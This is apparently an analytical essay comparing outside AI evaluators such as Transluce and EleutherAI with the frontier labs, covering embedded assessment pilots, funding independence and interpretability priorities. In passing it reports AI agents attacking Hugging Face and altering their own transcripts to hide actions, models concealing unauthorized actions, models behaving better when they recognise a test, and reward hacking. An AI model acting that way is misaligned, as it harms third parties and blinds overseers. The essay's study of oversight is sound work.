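|---|---|---|
| Incident investigations | Public web records | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| Neurons, circuits and WeirdChat | Downloadable models | Closed models |
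| o3 study | The model before its release | How OpenAI had trained it |
| Mental health evaluation | Models, some privileged access and anonymised usage patterns | Users' actual conversations |
| OpenAI pilot | Some internal models, tests and transcripts | Anything OpenAI declines to provide |

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked from the first four positions. That changed after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face in July. Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee-like access".

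Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In an open letter dated 18 September, the forum asked all frontier AI companies to accept embedded evaluators and proposed minimum conditions for them (Transluce, *Governance*). More than 200 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed it. Four days later, OpenAI published its own view of how outside assessments should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company set out four areas and seven principles, one of which is that developers should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

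This principle differs somewhat from Transluce's usual practice. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce normally gives a developer up to 60 days' notice before publishing a security vulnerability. For behavioural flaws such as deception or sycophancy, it decides case by case, and may publish without warning if there is no quick fix or if people would benefit from knowing which products are safer. The policy makes an exception for binding agreements with developers, and Transluce has now signed such an agreement.

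### The OpenAI pilot

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They will assess the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. The project therefore focuses more on the quality of OpenAI's tests than on the safety of its models. For example, if a test flagged 60 deceptive transcripts in a large sample and Transluce's staff found those and 40 more, the test would be missing 40% of the cases, and OpenAI's published rate of deception would be too low.

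The main terms are:

- **Access.** Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer, which OpenAI doesn't normally show to users. It also gets selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents that set out OpenAI's argument for a model's safety. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
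- **Money.** Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.
- **Staff.** OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Publication.** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
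- **Disputes.** Disagreements go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full report without redactions.

The access is much better than outsiders usually get. Raw reasoning could show that a model had identified an answer as false when it gave it, which the answer alone can't establish. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can tell whether a missing result is due to a refusal or to Transluce's own choice.

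The publication terms are more worrying. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to remove much of the evidence while leaving the conclusions in place. Transluce may say publicly if restrictions had a meaningful effect on its conclusions, but readers would have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't examine. OpenAI or the foundation that controls it also handles every stage of a dispute.

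The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter even more. Labs use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some of the risks begin during that internal use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, it could report the failure to the board committee. The public report would cover only the released models, which could leave readers more reassured than Transluce was.

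#### How it compares with the other pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names three other assessors: Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Each has a different subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks, no payment |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two reports |
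| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's pilot is much shorter than Apollo's and isn't mainly about interpretability, which OpenAI assigned to Goodfire. This may be a sensible division of work, but it means the public will probably learn least from the assessment of OpenAI's model internals.

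Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also quotes Apollo as stating that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's announcement doesn't explicitly include that assurance, but a redaction made only to avoid embarrassment would be hard to justify under its terms too.

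Critics have focused on the gap between these pilots and Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that the assessors' access is very narrow. She says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff can reveal problems that an evaluator didn't know to look for. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired in the autumn, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

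OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators had proposed minimum conditions two months earlier, although nobody had tested them at this scale. Transluce doesn't dispute the critics' main point, since its own announcement says the access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible assessors and let them in voluntarily, but that it hasn't kept the promise Altman made.

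The six-week pilot was due to start in early December 2026 and would run until mid-January 2027. As of 5 December, Transluce had published no findings or changes to the terms. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. OpenAI's response to Transluce's first requests for more access will be a better test of the arrangement than the terms themselves.

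### Who pays for independence

Transluce isn't taking OpenAI's money for the pilot, but lab employees provide much of its funding. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from AI developers themselves, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind weren't paying customers for Docent that year.

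Together, lab employees supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. Donors who give without conditions have no direct control over what Transluce publishes, but its staff know where the money comes from, and losing that much of its income would hurt any small organization. The donors also have an interest in their employers' success, especially if much of their wealth is in company shares.

Anthropic's employees gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI's did, and several of Transluce's most prominent findings have been about OpenAI. A sceptic could suspect Transluce of being too hard on OpenAI as easily as of being too soft on Anthropic. The incident investigations show little sign of bias. OpenAI confirmed that some of the agents were its own, and Transluce released the underlying data. The concern is stronger for rankings and judgement calls, such as whether a model's response to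 a distressed user was good enough.

#### The policy and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce's independence policy addresses the most direct conflicts of interest. Transluce won't accept funding that gives a donor editorial control or rules out a line of research. It holds no shares in AI developers, and nobody who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, may evaluate that developer's systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it must disclose any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. The disclosure rule covers the imbalance between Anthropic and OpenAI.

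The policy doesn't limit how much of Transluce's income can come from lab employees. It also permits paid evaluations for AI developers if both sides disclose the payment, though Transluce had done none by November 2026. It counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. A gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and still held its shares would not count toward the 32%. The published figures could therefore understate how much of Transluce's money ultimately comes from the labs' success.

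Transluce designed its conflict-of-interest policy to meet requirement 2.3 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Under that requirement, evaluators must publish such a policy and follow it. Transluce also has a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, which AEF-1 requires under 5.4. For the OpenAI pilot, Transluce has promised to document its working conditions according to the standard, which would let readers compare them with the conditions other evaluators accept.

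AEF-1 is a weaker safeguard than it might seem, because Transluce chairs the forum that wrote it. Following the standard shows that Transluce keeps to rules it helped set, which is better than having no rules, but it isn't an outside judgement that Transluce is independent. The main safeguard is disclosure. Transluce publishes the 32% and 6% figures, so readers can discount its findings if they think they should, and few organizations in the field give them enough information to do that.

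Transluce would benefit from more varied income. In its Manifund appeal, it said it was seeking $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund, and that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It was also a contractor to the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Government contracts make it less dependent on the labs' employees but more dependent on governments' priorities.

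#### EleutherAI

EleutherAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable breakdown. Its known supporters include Open Philanthropy and CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers. That isn't enough to work out what share of its income comes from the labs, their employees or their suppliers. A US charity's public tax return wouldn't show this either, because it gives totals but generally omits donors' names.

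The gap matters less for EleutherAI's interpretability work than it would for Transluce's evaluations. EleutherAI mainly publishes methods and code for open-weight models, and outsiders have found flaws in Delphi by running it themselves, which they can do no matter who funded it. Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat Transluce's assessment there, so readers will have to rely much more on Transluce's independence.

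## Comparing the outside groups with the labs

Independence is a reason to have outside evaluators, but much of Transluce and EleutherAI's work is developing methods, which the labs also do. If Anthropic would have published the same method two months later, a donation to the nonprofit made the method available two months sooner. The donor wants to know the nonprofit's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the organization had not existed.

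### How to judge an outside contribution

Five questions help to estimate what an outside group adds to the labs' work: who published first, whether other people can run the work, whether a lab adopted it, whether a lab would soon have done it anyway, and whether readers would have had reason to doubt the result if it had come from the company concerned.

Judging outside groups by whether labs use their tools can give a different answer from judging them by whether they got results first. A lab's decision to use a tool is good evidence that the tool is useful, but the lab may only have wanted to save its engineers a few weeks of work. Getting a result first matters little if nobody builds on it.

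Near-simultaneous discovery weakens a claim of impact because it is evidence that the idea would have appeared anyway. A rough formula helps to estimate how much is left:

$$\text{months gained} = p\,d + (1-p)\,T$$

Here $p$ is the chance that someone else would have published an equivalent method, $d$ is how many months later they would have published it, and $T$ is how many months the method stays useful. Suppose a nonprofit's method is useful for 24 months, and there was a 90% chance that a lab would have published an equivalent four months later. The nonprofit's expected contribution is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24, or 6 months of use. If the lab had been certain to publish, the contribution would be 4 months.

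Open release can preserve much more of the gain. Suppose that half the method's users work outside the labs, and that the lab would have published a paper but released nothing those users could run. They gain the full 24 months, so the average over all users rises from 6 months to 15. The gain is smaller if someone could have rebuilt the method from the paper.

For an outside assessment of a lab's model, $p$ should be the chance that another independent group, such as METR or Apollo Research, would have published it. If OpenAI publishes a reassuring test of its own chatbot, that isn't a substitute, because readers still lack an outside assessment.

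Among the cases so far, the two closest publication dates are those of two activation decoders. Transluce published Predictive Concept Decoders on 18 December 2025, and the Transformer Circuits Thread dates its post on Activation Oracles to the following day. If either team had given up, the other would still have published a general-purpose decoder that month. But both teams built on LatentQA, which Steinhardt had co-written a year earlier, so the close dates are poor evidence about how soon either decoder would have appeared without it.

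The labs' claims to impact deserve the same scrutiny. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders on 7 May 2026, Chalnev had already developed nearly the same method. Anthropic mainly made the method work on Claude, used it in a real audit and released trained versions for other models.

The formula leaves out what a nonprofit's staff and donors would otherwise have done. Some of Transluce's researchers might have worked on similar problems at a lab, with more computing power but less say over what they published. Its donors might have funded METR instead. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so any estimate of counterfactual impact is partly guesswork.

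### The cases side by side

The answers under "Would a lab soon have done it?" are judgements, based mostly on how close the labs' published work came.

| Work | First? | Can others run it? | Has a lab used it? | Would a lab soon have done it? | Needed an independent author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's feature pipeline, July 2024 | Not the basic method; apparently the cheap tests | Yes | Unclear | Probably the tests, less likely the open code | No |
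| Transluce's neuron descriptions, October 2024 | No, OpenAI in 2023 | Yes | Yes, Anthropic researchers | Less likely for Llama | No |
| Investigator agents, October 2024 | Nine months before Anthropic's auditing agents | Others have rebuilt part of the method | No, Anthropic built its own | Yes with prompting, unclear with training | No |
| LatentQA, December 2024 (Berkeley) | Apparently | Yes | Yes, Anthropic | Probably | No |
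| Self-explanation training, November 2025 | Apparently | Yes, on open models | Anthropic ran a related test | Unclear | No |
| Neuron circuits, November 2025 | Almost a year before Goodfire's essay | Yes | Unclear | Probably within a year | No |
| Predictive Concept Decoders, December 2025 | Tied with Activation Oracles | The method is public | Anthropic cites it | Yes | No |
| Docent | Unclear | Yes | Yes, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Yes, for internal use | No |
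| WeirdChat, July 2026 | Apparently | The transcripts are public | Unclear | Less likely for other companies' models | Partly |
| Mental health evaluation, August 2026 | Three weeks before OpenAI's benchmark | Planned for the end of 2026 | Labs supplied usage patterns | OpenAI did something similar | Yes |
| Incident investigations, September 2026 | Yes, for several incidents | The data is public | Not applicable | Perhaps not in public | Yes |

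LatentQA, Docent and the neuron descriptions are the clearest cases of adoption. A lab could have built any of them, though it would have had less reason to label every neuron in another company's model. The results that most needed an independent author came from conversations and public web records, and none of those results required reading a model's activations.

Transluce's founding argument, that the labs have a conflict of interest, is a stronger reason for its evaluations than for its interpretability research on open models. Anyone can test a description of a Llama neuron, whoever wrote it. Independence would matter more if an outside group used a decoder on a closed model and reported that the model had concealed something.

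A better argument for the interpretability work is that it was released openly. Transluce counted more than 12,000 downloads of its neuron descriptions, though this is a crude measure because one script can account for many downloads and most people who download a data set never publish anything with it. Anthropic researchers used the descriptions two years later, and critics could find the flaws in EleutherAI's scoring because its code was public.

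### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

What a lab would have done anyway depends on its plans, and two of the three main labs have described a change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer the main goal of Google DeepMind's team. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and seem important for making advanced AI safe, and it tries simple methods first.

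It measures progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task has an objective result, and success on it should make researchers believe they are closer to their real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising the tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

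That project didn't require a full account of how Claude works. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

The change also reflects the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. The team had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but later concluded that it would have learned faster from proxy tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things they hadn't expected.

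EleutherAI's pipeline is open to the same criticism. Its scores measure whether a description predicts a feature's activations, not whether it helps anyone catch a dangerous model. Transluce has done more work that would count as a proxy task, such as predicting how a model's beliefs about its user affect its answers.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team gives more urgent reasons for a similar change, including that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens only in activations, monitors will have to read them.

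The other reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation led to its decision. Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into these investigations and into explaining them to the public.

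The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and it continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic has changed its emphasis, but it has not left sparse autoencoders, one of its older tools, to nonprofits and other outsiders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a new kind of sparse autoencoder from its fellows programme, which averages over turns of a conversation.

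### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI continues to work on monitoring written reasoning, but it has also looked outside for help with model internals. In the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the research of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. OpenAI was considering paying billions of dollars for the startup.

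Goodfire refused to sell to OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. It is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why OpenAI might want outside help. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 agent transcripts, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

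Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the model's activations without either report describing it. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Owning a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a lab can study it after an incident.

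### Where the work overlaps and where it doesn't

The labs' new priorities bring them closer to Transluce's work. Activation decoders are one way to detect thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Transluce's November reports on the side effects of fine-tuning address nearly the same problem as Anthropic's plan to anticipate the effects of training. Goodfire works in the same area. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from a model's activations. Goodfire says the probes are efficient enough to run in real time and at scale.

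Overlap can be useful when labs and outside groups test the same idea on different models. Such tests revealed the disagreement over whether models explain themselves best. But an outside group has a weaker claim to impact if it publishes results on small open models just before a lab publishes results on a frontier model.

The labs seem to have an even greater advantage in finding the causes of bad behaviour, because this often requires the training data. For some questions, outsiders can use public training data instead. Ai2, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes its post-training data and code as well as its models. Goodfire used them to predict how preference training would change a model, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. EleutherAI or Transluce could do similar work without help from the frontier labs. The results might not apply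 to frontier models, which have different training data and much more reinforcement learning, but outsiders could at least check the whole explanation.

Outside groups could also build tools for long agent runs. The Google DeepMind team wrote in 2025 that most existing interpretability techniques struggled with large models acting over long periods in complex environments, a description that fits the July attack. Natural language autoencoders are still too slow to describe every token of a long run, and Docent analyzes only the transcript. Outsiders could combine the two approaches on open-weight agents, using the transcript to choose which moments to decode, though the labs have an obvious reason to build this as well.

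Fewer researchers now do long-term work on how neural networks compute, too. Whether nonprofits should take it up depends on why the labs moved away. If Google DeepMind is right that progress was slow because researchers had no good measure of usefulness, an outside group could repeat the mistake with less computing power. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment.

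One commenter on their post argued that asking for a clear route to impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. Another replied that most progress is incremental. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that researchers should decide whether they are trying to understand a model or improve a metric, since a decoder can do well on a test and still hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. The work on confabulation gives this objection some support, but it is a reason to choose better proxy tasks, such as tests on models with known secrets, rather than to abandon them.

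A third commenter thought proxy tasks especially suited a large lab because it could work through many of them. That would leave small groups with an advantage in slower questions, but only if their funders are patient. Neither nonprofit's main goal is to fully reverse-engineer models. Transluce's own plan depends on computing power, and its fundraising appeal proposed increasing its compute budget tenfold.

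### People move between them

The labs and outside groups exchange so many researchers that it is hard to treat them as separate. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) listed research problems. Its authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode Research, Apollo Research and several universities, among other places. Groups that share a list of problems sometimes solve the same one at about the same time.

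Several of the people in this history have since moved, or had moved already:

| Researcher | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | EleutherAI | OpenAI |
| Jacob Steinhardt | OpenAI | Transluce |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Goodfire |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | METR |
| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo Research | Google DeepMind |
| Curt Tigges | Decode Research | Goodfire |
| Aryaman Arora | Transluce's circuit papers | Anthropic |

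Arora, first author on Transluce's two main circuit papers, joined Anthropic in 2026. The hire is evidence that the work was good, and Arora's knowledge may have more effect at Anthropic, where it can contribute to research on Claude. But Transluce lost a researcher who could have continued the work in public, and Anthropic decides how much of the later work to release.

Nonprofits benefit when lab staff join them. Transluce says that its technical staff include former Google DeepMind scientists and that it regularly competes with the top labs for talent and wins. Former lab staff can use their knowledge of how companies train and test models when they evaluate them. But they may also own shares in the company they are evaluating or have friends there, and Transluce's rules cover shares more easily than friendships.

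### The case for leaving interpretability to the labs

The labs can study the models that matter most, including those they haven't released. They can save copies of a model during training, search its training data and change the next version when they find a fault. Anthropic relied on this access when it traced the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6.

The labs' advantage may be growing. If the newest models are the best at reasoning silently, an older open-weight model is a worse substitute for studying that ability. Outsiders can train a smaller model to hide something, such as a secret word, but its method may differ from the way a frontier model conceals a plan.

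The labs have more money, too. OpenAI considered spending more than 450 times as much on Goodfire as Transluce was trying to raise for a year. The labs can also hire people whose outside work impresses them, as Anthropic did with Arora. On this view, a donor who wants better interpretability should expect the labs to pay for it, since they now need it to explain their incidents and monitor their models.

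A lab that can do useful work won't necessarily do it. Google DeepMind had the models and computing power in 2024 but thinks it spent much of that year measuring the wrong things. OpenAI owned the model that led the July attack, but its published investigation apparently relied on transcripts. Outside groups can try approaches that the labs have neglected, and the labs can adopt any that work.

Researchers at two of the labs have described Transluce's work as early or original. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote on the Transluce fundraising page that it had a knack for finding important problems early. Ethan Perez of Anthropic called its work "among the best safety research out there" and praised its fresh approaches to interpretability. People who comment on a fundraising page usually want the fundraiser to succeed, and neither researcher said that the labs would have missed these ideas.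 Still, both were well placed to know what their own companies were working on, so their view deserves some weight.

### The case for outside groups

Labs mostly study their own models, whereas Transluce compared 77 model variants from several companies in its mental health evaluation, and WeirdChat covers models from the United States and China. Labs can also test their rivals' models, as Anthropic has done with Bloom, but readers have reason to be sceptical if a lab's own model comes out ahead.

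Outside groups also have more reason to make tools that work for other people. Anthropic has released a good deal of code too, including Petri and its natural language autoencoders, but a company can stop maintaining a tool when its priorities change. A group that exists to support outside research has a stronger reason to keep its tools working, although it can run out of money.

Labs also publish unwelcome findings about themselves. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results were misleading. But readers can't know which results a lab has decided to keep private. Transluce says its policy on disclosing flaws explicitly preserves its freedom to publish good-faith research, and its reports on attempted hacks of government sites are the kind of finding that a company might prefer to release later or in less detail.

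Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI labs. The company's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations suggests that it doesn't think its own reports are enough. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of its research done by AI.

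If Anthropic keeps that promise, outsiders could have a lab's access and still judge independently, and the labs would lose some of their advantage. The OpenAI pilot's terms fall well short of this because they ban publishing results about internal-only models.

An outside group can also be independent, open and early without changing much. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce said its most likely form of failure was moderate success, in which it would build tools that people use but that don't change how anyone understands AI, or would improve oversight more slowly than AI advances.
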